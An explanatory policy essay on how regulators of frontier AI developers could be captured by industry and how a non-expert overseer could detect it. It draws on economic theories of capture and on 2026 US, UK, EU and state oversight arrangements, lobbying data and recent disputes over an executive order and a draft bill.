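# Regulatory capture of AI regulators: how it would arise and how a government without technical expertise could detect it

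## What regulatory capture is and who oversees AI developers

Regulatory capture happens when a body meant to constrain an industry comes to serve it instead. The economist George Stigler popularised the idea in 1971, arguing that industries acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. People have since applied the term to almost any regulatory failure, so a narrower definition helps. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reserve it for regulation that moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

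Under this definition, the firms must have worked for the change, because a mistake, a coincidence or a good policy can also suit the industry. A single lenient decision is not capture. Carpenter and Moss concede that they will miss some real cases with this standard, but they think false diagnoses are currently the more common error. The "public interest" is hard to define. They do not pick a measure of it, but they ask anyone alleging capture to commit to an account of it that argument or evidence could overturn. In ProMarket, Carpenter offers a shortcut, which is to infer the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. A minister can do the equivalent without any view on how AI works. The shortcut helps less where there is no statute, and Congress has yet to pass one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

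The Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the best American example. Until Congress abolished it, the Board decided which airlines could serve which routes, and established carriers faced little new competition. Donald Baker, a Justice Department antitrust official, told a Senate subcommittee in 1975 that regulatory agencies had generally used their broad discretion to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate, and that the Board was no exception. But Carpenter and Moss note that even in this case, proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the favouritism is still hard to find.

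### Kinds of capture

The Board's case is one of entry-barrier capture, in which regulation keeps rivals out. An AI version would be a licence so expensive to obtain that only today's leading companies could afford it. Corrosive capture instead leaves rules less strict, or less strictly enforced, than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. An AI version would be a regulator that accepted a developer's own safety tests because the developer had talked it out of running any itself. An overseer who watches only for leniency will miss a company that lobbies for a tough rule because the rule will hurt its competitors more.

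Carpenter and Moss think most plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive. Part of the reason may be that a whole industry can unite behind lower costs, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others. AI policy specialists have similar worries. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 of them about the United States for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and found that they mainly feared no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some policy goals over others. The last of these fits neither category neatly, because a regulator could be strict about one hazard and largely ignore another, and the industry might be content with that.

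Capture also varies in degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. The distinction depends on the effect on the public, not on motive, so a regulator that cared only about the industry's interests could still count as weakly captured if its work left the public better off than no regulation would. In the same book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that strong capture is far less common. If they are right, an overseer who finds some undue influence usually has reason to repair the regulator rather than close it.

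A regulator that is merely feeble could be worse than none if it falsely reassures people. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". The letter is one interested party's prediction, as Carpenter and Moss point out, and does not prove that the Commission behaved that way. With AI, if a hospital skips its own checks because a regulator has approved a model, and the approval is worthless, patients are less safe than they would have been without the approval. The remedy in such a case is more likely to be to replace the regulator than to abolish it.

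Companies can influence their regulators in several ways. The most obvious is money, through campaign contributions or the prospect of a well-paid job at a regulated company. Firms can also threaten a regulator with political or legal retaliation, which works even on officials who want nothing from them. In information capture, firms gain influence by controlling the information a regulator depends on or by flooding the regulator with information. Cultural capture is subtler, because officials who share the industry's outlook, social circle or views about who is clever may come to see problems as the industry does without noticing the change.

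Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to cultural capture as to other forms, so a shared outlook counts only if firms deliberately fostered it for their own benefit. This condition is hard to meet in AI, where officials and company researchers may have trained in the same university departments and reached the same views before taking their jobs. A shared outlook that arose this way is not capture, though it could lead to equally bad decisions.

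In interviews with Wei and colleagues, specialists most often named agenda-setting as a channel of influence (15 of 17 interviews), followed by advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10) and information management (9). The media and cultural capture through status each came up in seven interviews. The specialists rarely mentioned direct payment. These counts indicate which channels informed people had in mind in 2024, but they don't measure how far any channel had changed policy.

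### The chain of oversight and two kinds of ignorance

Oversight of AI involves up to four parties. The developer is a company that builds the most capable models and is subject to the rules. The regulator has the power to set or enforce those rules. An assessor may work alongside the regulator or in place of it. It is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or audits its safety practices but cannot impose anything. The overseer, which may be a minister, a legislature, a court or an audit office, must judge whether the regulator is doing its job. The overseer has authority over the regulator, and the regulator has authority over the developer. But the overseer relies on information that starts with the developer and passes through the regulator or assessor, and any of them can leave things out.

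A lack of expertise can weaken oversight at two points. The first is the regulator, which may be unable to check the developer. The developer built the model, holds the test results and employs more specialists, and testing is hard even for people with full access. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on what the key risks are. Still, governments know roughly how to address a regulator's lack of expertise: they can pay for staff and computing power, and give the regulator a legal right to documents and models.

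An overseer may also be unable to check an expert regulator, and the usual remedies do not solve this problem. Suppose a government hires two hundred first-rate engineers for its AI regulator, and the minister then receives a report that a new model is safe to release. The model may be safe, or the engineers may have dropped the one test that the developer disliked. The report could be identical in either case, so the minister is no better able to tell which is true than before the hiring. If anything, the minister is in a worse position, because overruling two hundred experts takes more nerve than overruling five.

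A minister who hires an independent adviser still has to judge the adviser, who probably comes from the same small pool of people as the regulator's staff and the developer's. An honest regulator that cannot inspect a model can say so and ask for more power, but a captured regulator has no reason to report its capture and, if the capture is cultural, may be unaware of it. The minister therefore hears much the same reassurance whether all is well or the regulator has stopped checking.

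In some industries accidents eventually correct the picture. That is poor comfort where the harm in question might be rare, delayed or very large.

The overseer's problem is harder but also narrower. A minister has to decide only whether the regulator reached its verdict honestly, not whether the model is safe, and anyone can understand much of the evidence on that (dates, deleted passages, who met whom). The overseer must avoid mistaking inability for capture, because a regulator that cannot test a model and one that has chosen not to will both produce thin reports.

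### Who oversees frontier developers in December 2026

The main US testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models for safety and capability. It was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but in September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

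CAISSI tests models under a voluntary scheme. An executive order in June asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The order led to a federal framework, which the administration finalised in August. The White House did not publish the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, September). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

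"De facto" is fair because the government has shown that it can stop a release by other means. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next one. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The federal government can therefore compel developers, but it does so through the Commerce Department and the White House, under a law written for other purposes, and the bargaining leaves an overseer little to examine.

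CAISSI is in a weak state. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there, and a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

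Some critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. On the public evidence, this is not yet capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because the known actor is the White House, and the one developer on record, OpenAI, asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. But the episode does show how a lack of information hampers oversight, since without the reports Congress cannot easily tell whether the centre has found nothing or has been told to keep quiet.

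On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a voluntary accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signatories are due to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

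Elsewhere, overseers' powers vary widely. The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 without statutory powers, and the institute relies on developers' agreement. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Three American states have also legislated. The dates and deadlines given below for those states come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

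| Body or law | What it can compel | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Nothing itself; it tests models under a voluntary framework | Operating, without a permanent head |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Nothing by statute; it tests by agreement | Operating since 2023 |
| AI Office (EU) | Documents, access to models for evaluation, and corrective measures up to withdrawal from the market; the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 under the Act |
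| SB 53 (California) | A published safety framework, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours, from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | From 1 January 2027; registration is open |
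| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

Of these, only the EU AI Office can examine a model against the developer's wishes. The California and New York laws mostly require documents that the developer writes. Outsiders can hold a company to the promises it publishes, but state officials still begin with the developer's own account. The Illinois audits will add an outside view, although the developer hires the auditor. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will also soon start designating and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks. Somebody will need to check those organisations too.

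Congress may change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, while MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent organisations. None of the three would override stronger state laws. This matters for capture because federal pre-emption can weaken oversight. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two US bank regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and thrifts they supervised. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed now, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so American overseers will probably have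 to work with the voluntary scheme and the state laws until at least the middle of 2028.

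## Why a regulator might side with the developers it regulates

Suppose a lenient safety rule is worth a total of $1 billion to five developers and costs 330 million Americans about $3 each. Each developer has $200 million at stake and is willing to pay lawyers and lobbyists to defend the rule, while hardly any citizen will spend an afternoon reading it to save $3. Most economic theories of capture start from this imbalance, and an overseer can use those theories to estimate how strongly the industry influences its regulator.

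### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, list what he thought industries want from government: subsidies, control over who may enter the market, rules on substitute or complementary products, and fixed prices. Subsidies are usually not the first choice, because new entrants can claim a share of them, whereas an entry barrier keeps entrants out. In return, industries offer campaign contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party members and help getting out the vote. Voters could in principle outweigh this influence, but each has little reason to learn about a proposal, and a large group is harder to organise than a small one.

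Stigler thought that economists who criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads made no more sense than someone criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that preaching to the commissioners would achieve nothing, and that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers".

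Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. He found that in the 1930s, states with shorter railroad hauls, where trucks competed most directly with trains, set stricter limits on truck weights, and he took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese cite an alternative explanation from Carpenter. Sparsely populated states have longer hauls and also emptier roads, on which heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety could have produced the same pattern. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, Washington had also deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that industries control their regulation. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later colleague, argued in an essay excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) that the article's lasting impact came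 more from its question than from its answer.

Peltzman had amended the answer himself. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, assumed that a regulator wants political support and chooses how much wealth to move from one group to another. In his notation, the regulator's net support is:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of potential voters, n is the number who benefit, f is the probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator, and h is the probability that a loser opposes it. A bigger transfer raises both f and h, but each extra dollar adds less support and more opposition than the last. The regulator therefore stops before the industry has everything it wants. Peltzman also showed that a regulator gains by exploiting differences within each group, so some producers may lose even when most win. He concluded that agencies will not serve a single economic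 interest exclusively.

If Peltzman is right, a captured AI regulator would be lenient on some issues but not others. It might be strict about chatbots for children, which many voters care about, and lax about the wording of a test protocol, which almost nobody reads. An overseer who looked only at the chatbot rules would see no sign of capture.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought economic theories of regulators' motives were misguided, and in the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test them, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. He granted that officials are not selfless and that "They, too, respond to rewards", in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) reproduces. But he argued that they also act from belief in their agency's mission and from professional pride. An engineer who cares what other engineers think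 has a reason not to sign a report that they would laugh at. In AI, this pride could either strengthen or weaken a government specialist's independence from developers, because many of the peers whose respect the specialist wants work for them.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses payroll data on 22 million US federal employees to estimate how many officials respond to the prospect of an industry job. Restrictions on later employment apply only to officials whose base salary exceeds a threshold, so an official who wants to keep the option of an industry job open has a reason to stay just below it. In agencies with broad powers, little supervision by elected officials and frequent contact with high-paying industries, 32% of regulators stayed just below the threshold, giving up 5% of their potential wage. These regulators also issued fewer rules, and rules that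 cost less to comply with. Most officials in these agencies showed no such response, which fits Wilson's view, although some of them may have had no industry job in prospect.

### How a regulator could profit from silence

Stigler made little effort to separate legislators from the officials who work for them. That leaves out the overseer's main worry, which is that officials may favour the industry without the legislature knowing. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, built a model of exactly this situation, with a firm, an agency and Congress in place of the developer, the regulator and the overseer. Their firm is a monopoly with secret costs, but a developer with a secret safety problem is in much the same position. The model, which they first circulated as a 1988 working paper, runs as follows:

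1. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run. Congress, which pays the firm's costs, does not.
2. The agency investigates. Sometimes it finds the truth and can prove it, and sometimes it finds nothing.
3. The agency reports to Congress. It cannot forge proof, so the only lie open to it is to claim that it found nothing.
4. If Congress is in the dark, it has to leave a low-cost firm some extra profit, since otherwise the firm would pretend to have high costs. Proof would let Congress take that profit away, so the firm gains from the agency's silence.
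5. The firm can offer the agency something in return, but value leaks away in the process. A benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm more than $1, because a bribe carries legal risk and officials would rather have cash than its equivalent in dinners.

Congress can block the deal by paying the agency a bonus for proof, as long as the bonus is at least as large as the most the firm could deliver to the agency. It also benefits from shrinking the firm's extra profit by rewarding the firm less for cutting costs. In the main version of the model, the firm never pays a bribe, so an overseer could find no trace of corruption even though the public is paying for the bonus and a less efficient firm to prevent it.

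In this model, a high-cost firm has no reason to pay for the regulator's silence, because it would lose nothing if its costs were proven. Similarly, a developer with a safe AI model gains nothing when a regulator hides a good test result. A developer with a bad result, however, would want to pay for a report that the tests found nothing or were inconclusive.

Firms rarely win regulators over with cash. Laffont and Tirole think future jobs matter more, and they also list friendships, help for politicians who have influence over the agency, and an industry's restraint in criticising the agency in public. They quote a former assistant secretary of defense, who said that contractors offered positions to officers who "have demonstrated their appreciation for industry's particular problems and commitments". *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a firm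 might prefer jobs to hidden payments even if it could get away with either. Everyone can see a job offer, so it shows the next regulator that the firm keeps its promise to reward favourable treatment.

### A condition for honesty

A simplified version of the model gives a condition under which honesty pays:

s + pF ≥ kB

On the right, B is the developer's gain if the regulator hides the evidence, and k is the share of that gain that reaches the regulator. On the left, s is the regulator's reward for reporting, p is the chance that someone exposes a concealment, and F is the penalty if that happens. Laffont and Tirole have no separate p and F because they include the risk of punishment in the cost of making a side-payment. Separating them makes it easier to see what an overseer can change, but k should then leave out the risk of punishment, or the sum will count it twice.

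Suppose a regulator's tests reveal a dangerous flaw in a new model, and reporting it would delay the release and cost the developer $200 million. If the officials conceal the flaw, they gain 5% of that amount, or $10 million, mostly through better job prospects. They get no reward for reporting it. If the concealment is exposed, they lose a combined $40 million in fines, pensions and future earnings. The chance of exposure would have to reach 25% for the expected penalty to match the $10 million gain. If the chance is only 10%, the expected penalty is $4 million, and the officials gain $6 million on average by keeping quiet.

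Each of the usual remedies moves one term. The changes below are also invented, and each starts from the original example.

| Remedy | Change | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward officials for reporting proven faults | s rises from $0 to $4 million | 15% |
| Increase the penalty for concealment | F rises from $40 million to $80 million | 12.5% |
| Restrict gifts and later jobs from developers | k falls from 5% to 2% | 10% |
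| Lower the stakes of a single decision, for example by allowing a restricted release in place of a ban | B falls from $200 million to $100 million | 12.5% |
| Have someone else re-check the regulator's work | p rises from 10% to 25% | 25%, which the regulator now faces |

Each of these remedies has drawbacks. A reward for reporting faults works well only if officials cannot invent them. Laffont and Tirole's main model assumes that evidence cannot be forged, but AI test results are easier to argue about than a proven cost, and a bonus for each fault might lead officials to report some doubtful ones. Restrictions on later jobs discourage specialists from joining the government. They may also achieve little. Kalmenovitz et al. estimate that doubling the length of the federal restriction would reduce the distortion in officials' incentives by only 2.7%. Very heavy penalties could frighten honest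 officials into avoiding difficult investigations.

Penalties are also limited, because officials can lose only what they have. If the most they could lose in the example were $8 million, they would still gain $2 million by staying silent, even if they were certain to be exposed. Checking alone would then not deter them, and the overseer would also have to reduce the reward by shrinking the developer's stake or the share of it that reaches officials.

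An overseer's ignorance lowers p, the chance of exposure, which is the chance that somebody looks at a case multiplied by the chance that they recognise a concealment. Suppose a minister's staff review half of the regulator's decisions but would notice a missing test only one time in five. Then p is 10%. Reviewing every decision would raise it to 20%, which is still too low in the example. The staff would do better to keep reviewing half the decisions and learn to spot a missing test more than half the time. They may not need to understand the test to do this, because repeating part of an inspection can also reveal an omission.

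Nobody knows the true values of these terms for any AI regulator, so the condition is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating how likely capture is. It also shows only that a regulator would be tempted, not that it has been captured. Carpenter and Moss compare a motive for capture to a son's bitter argument with his father shortly before the father's murder, which gives the police a reason to investigate the son but not to convict him. They criticize formal models like Laffont and Tirole's because they lack empirical tests and have limited application to the kinds of capture that matter most for policy.

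Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress serves the public, which they call an oversimplification. A real minister may not want to hear bad news about a national champion. An official who reports it then damages their own career, and s is negative. Some critics expect the White House to soften CAISI's findings. If they are right, CAISI's staff may already face a similar situation.

### Dependence without a deal

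A regulator may also side with developers because it has very little evidence of its own. *A Theory of Soft Capture* (Gautier and Agrell, 2011) describes a regulator that must pay for its own investigation, while the firm offers less accurate information for free. The regulator passes on the firm's information and saves the expense, and the firm keeps more of its profit. Because they exchange no favours, a search for favours would not detect this kind of capture, and banning regulators from later taking jobs in the industry would not prevent it.

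Complexity makes a regulator more likely to side with the industry it regulates. After the financial crisis of 2007, some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while others wanted to keep them intact and give regulators more capacity to watch them. The second camp largely prevailed. McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, takes up that debate and worries that officials in a complex field struggle to build expertise that does not come from the industry.

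McCarty later turned the idea into a formal model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows far more than anyone else about what each policy would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. As policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm prefers, even if every official is honest.

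The model's second result suggests a drawback to having a tougher regulator. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. In AI, developers' internal safety tests are a large part of the evidence available to outsiders. If a regulator turned every weakness a developer disclosed into a new restriction, the developer would have a reason to look for fewer weaknesses. A law can require particular tests, but it can't easily make a company search imaginatively for faults it would rather not find.

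A regulator's dependence on developers counts as capture only if developers work to maintain it against the public interest, for instance by lobbying against the regulator's testing budget. The overseer has to fix the dependence whether or not it is capture, but punishing officials makes sense only if they had a real alternative.

### How strong the pull is in AI

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument about concentrated gains to AI and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson also notes that agencies short of expertise turn to the industry's specialists, and concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law, such as liability for harm, and let courts adapt it case by case. The worry is reasonable, but Dickinson gives reasons to expect capture without measuring it in AI. The risk of capture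 also doesn't establish the conclusion by itself, since a weakly captured regulator can still be better than none. Courts that hear claims against developers will need independent experts too.

The small number of leading developers makes a regulator more likely to side with them. Six companies signed September's White House accord, and a group that small can agree on a position and share the cost of promoting it with little free riding. A large developer could also easily outspend CAISSI, which has a $10 million budget, on tests and technical arguments.

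The prospect of a high salary at a developer tempts an official to be lenient only if leniency makes the offer more likely or more generous. When specialists are scarce, a developer may hire them whatever their record, and it may even prefer a strict inspector who knows where other companies fail. A study of American bank regulators gives this some support. PBS reported that Amit Seru and his co-authors found more regulators leaving their agencies when enforcement was high, whereas fewer should have left if they were simply trading leniency for jobs. The more certain harm from scarcity is that it leaves the agency with too few people to check what developers tell it.

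Rapid change in AI strengthens most of the pressures on a regulator to side with developers. A developer can lose its lead if it is delayed by a few weeks, so a favourable decision is worth more to it. By the time anyone re-examines that decision, the developer may have replaced the model and the officials may have moved on, so favouritism is less likely to be exposed. Officials' expertise also goes out of date quickly, and the people best able to update it work for the developers. For these reasons, dependence on developers' knowledge probably influences AI regulators more than personal reward does, though there is little direct evidence on either.

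Public attention discourages a regulator from siding with developers. Stigler's argument relies on voters who don't think a rule is worth reading about, and a regulator has more to lose from a bad decision if it expects journalists and legislators to study it. But attention tends to follow accidents and scandals, and it is hard to keep the public interested in details such as how many times an inspector repeated a test. Companies can also spend money to reduce opposition, as Peltzman's model allows.

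Rival developers may be a better safeguard, because they have the expertise to recognise a lenient inspection of a competitor and a commercial reason to complain about it. They may also disagree about the rules, such as whether to require a costly licence. But Laffont and Tirole found that pressures from different groups can add up instead of cancelling out. In one of their examples, a polluting firm wants Congress to remain ignorant of its costs so that it can keep its extra profit. Local residents also want Congress to remain ignorant, because it then orders less production, which reduces pollution. As long as Congress cannot shut the firm down, the firm's profit rises as the residents become better organised. Two AI developers could likewise fight over a licence and both prefer silence about a flaw that their models share. Rivalry therefore protects better against favours to one developer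 than against leniency that benefits all of them.

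## How developers can shape the rules

A developer that wants lenient treatment would often do better to change the rules than to win over the inspector who enforces them. A favourable rule constrains even honest officials, and nobody has to hide a test result. Most of this influence is legal, and some of it benefits the public because companies know things about their models that legislators need to learn.

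### From agenda to final text

Before anyone drafts a rule, legislators have to decide which dangers it should address. Specialists told Wei and colleagues that companies host workshops and presentations for policymakers, where they frame the question of which AI risks matter. One researcher thought the focus on text and image generation had led to police, military and surveillance uses being ignored. Companies also regularly argue that the United States can't stay ahead of China if it regulates general-purpose models.

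Few legislative offices have the technical staff to draft AI legislation alone. Companies help fund some technical posts in government and publish voluntary safety policies that legislators can borrow from. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. That could be a loss for the public, or it could mean that the office recognized a proposal as unworkable.

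A rule also needs a trigger, a measure that determines which models it covers. Many laws use the amount of computation that went into training. Suppose a bill covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and eight models qualify. If lobbyists persuade the legislature to raise the threshold to 10^26, perhaps only two still qualify. The duties are as strict as before, but they no longer apply to the other six models. An EU think-tank researcher described industry attempts to raise the thresholds in the EU's AI Act. Raising a threshold isn't always a concession to industry, since a low one may cover models that pose little danger.

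Developers can shape exemptions in a similar way. Companies sought a broad exemption for open-source models in the AI Act, and they have tried to move duties from developers to deployers, the businesses that build products on the models. Two of the specialists independently cited Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

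Developers lobby at every stage. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission were with industry. Trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, according to a congressional staffer. They can also make politicians think a whole industry agrees with a position that its largest members chose.

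Developers also give campaign money to more than one side of the debate over AI regulation. In February Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First, which backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. Leading the Future, a billionaire-backed political action committee that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million over the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

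All these figures measure lobbying effort. Companies probably lobby hardest against the rules that threaten them most, so a country with heavy lobbying could still adopt strict rules.

### What interviews and news coverage can show

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees were current and former congressional staffers, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

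Interviewees named agenda-setting and advocacy most often. Information management came fourth, and mostly means that companies withhold information or release it selectively. Only one interviewee mentioned companies flooding officials with information, and only one mentioned deliberate delay. The table may have prompted people to name channels they would otherwise have been unlikely to think of. The sample was also small and not random, and it left out the developers' own view of what they were doing.

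Influence over academic research, the third most common answer, deserves an overseer's attention because it can work without changing anybody's mind. Companies can fund researchers who already agree with them, or offer them advisory posts and access to computing power that universities lack. Each researcher is sincere, but those whose views suit the industry have more money and get more attention. A minister therefore can't detect this influence by asking whether an adviser is honest.

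Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many were worried about the amount of industry influence. They named 14 goals for AI regulation but broadly agreed on only one, preventing harm, which was supported in 15 interviews. Without agreement on the goals, it is hard to say that a policy has moved away from the public interest.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) worked from published material instead. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports, and looked for them in 100 news articles. The articles were published around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases that fitted a pattern.

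Two of the most common categories were narrative capture, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and elusion of law, which Birhane and colleagues use to cover violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Their definition of capture is broader than Carpenter and Moss's. Breaking a copyright law does not in itself redirect the regulator, and a company that says red tape is harmful may be lobbying unsuccessfully, or may be right. The 249 cases are therefore better read as a list of conduct worth checking than as instances of capture.

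Neither specialists' recollections nor news stories can establish that lobbying changed a rule, because neither shows which rule the government would have adopted without it. News coverage also favours open conflict. Journalists can report a leaked letter that failed to persuade anyone, but they will rarely hear about a clause that an official dropped after a friendly phone call. Counts like these could therefore overstate the influence of public campaigns and miss private lobbying.

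### The executive order of June 2026

Three disputes from this year show how much harder it is to identify capture in a particular rule. President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but the administration pulled it when technology leaders had already assembled at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft provided for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

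Trump said he did not like "certain aspects" of the earlier version of the executive order on AI. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House was concerned about American competitiveness. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, relays reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry leaders. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the final order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans (King & Spalding, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

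The calls, followed by a postponement and a shorter review, could mean that the industry persuaded the president, or that he already worried about competitiveness and the callers reinforced his view. Nobody has published what the callers asked for. PBS reported that some in the industry had expected a review longer than 30 days, so at least some companies seem to have been prepared for one.

The cut may also have mattered less than it appears. Both texts ruled out mandatory licensing, and a developer could have declined a 90-day review as easily as a 30-day one. Any loss to the public depends on what government testers would have done with the other 60 days. A legislator without technical knowledge can ask the testers how long their previous evaluations took and which tests they had to drop for lack of time. The shorter window made little difference if most evaluations took three weeks, but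 if most took ten, the White House should have to explain why it chose 30 days.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill on AI safety that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models, and the developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

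The procedure drew more criticism than the thresholds. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, one of the main bills before Congress. Under Anthropic's text:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
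- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no deference to the department or to the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the text does not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
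- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

The word "imminent" could decide a court case. Suppose government testers and two outside evaluators all conclude that a model would help a competent biologist make a dangerous pathogen, but none of them can say whether anyone is about to try. Commerce might well lose, even though nobody disputes the test results.

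The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim wrote that FRONTIER treats the state laws in much the same way but lacks the ban on suspensions. Unless the text has changed, this seems to contradict the comparison in which Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote that FRONTIER leaves stronger state laws in place. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, to be the best federal framework so far but still harmful on balance, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

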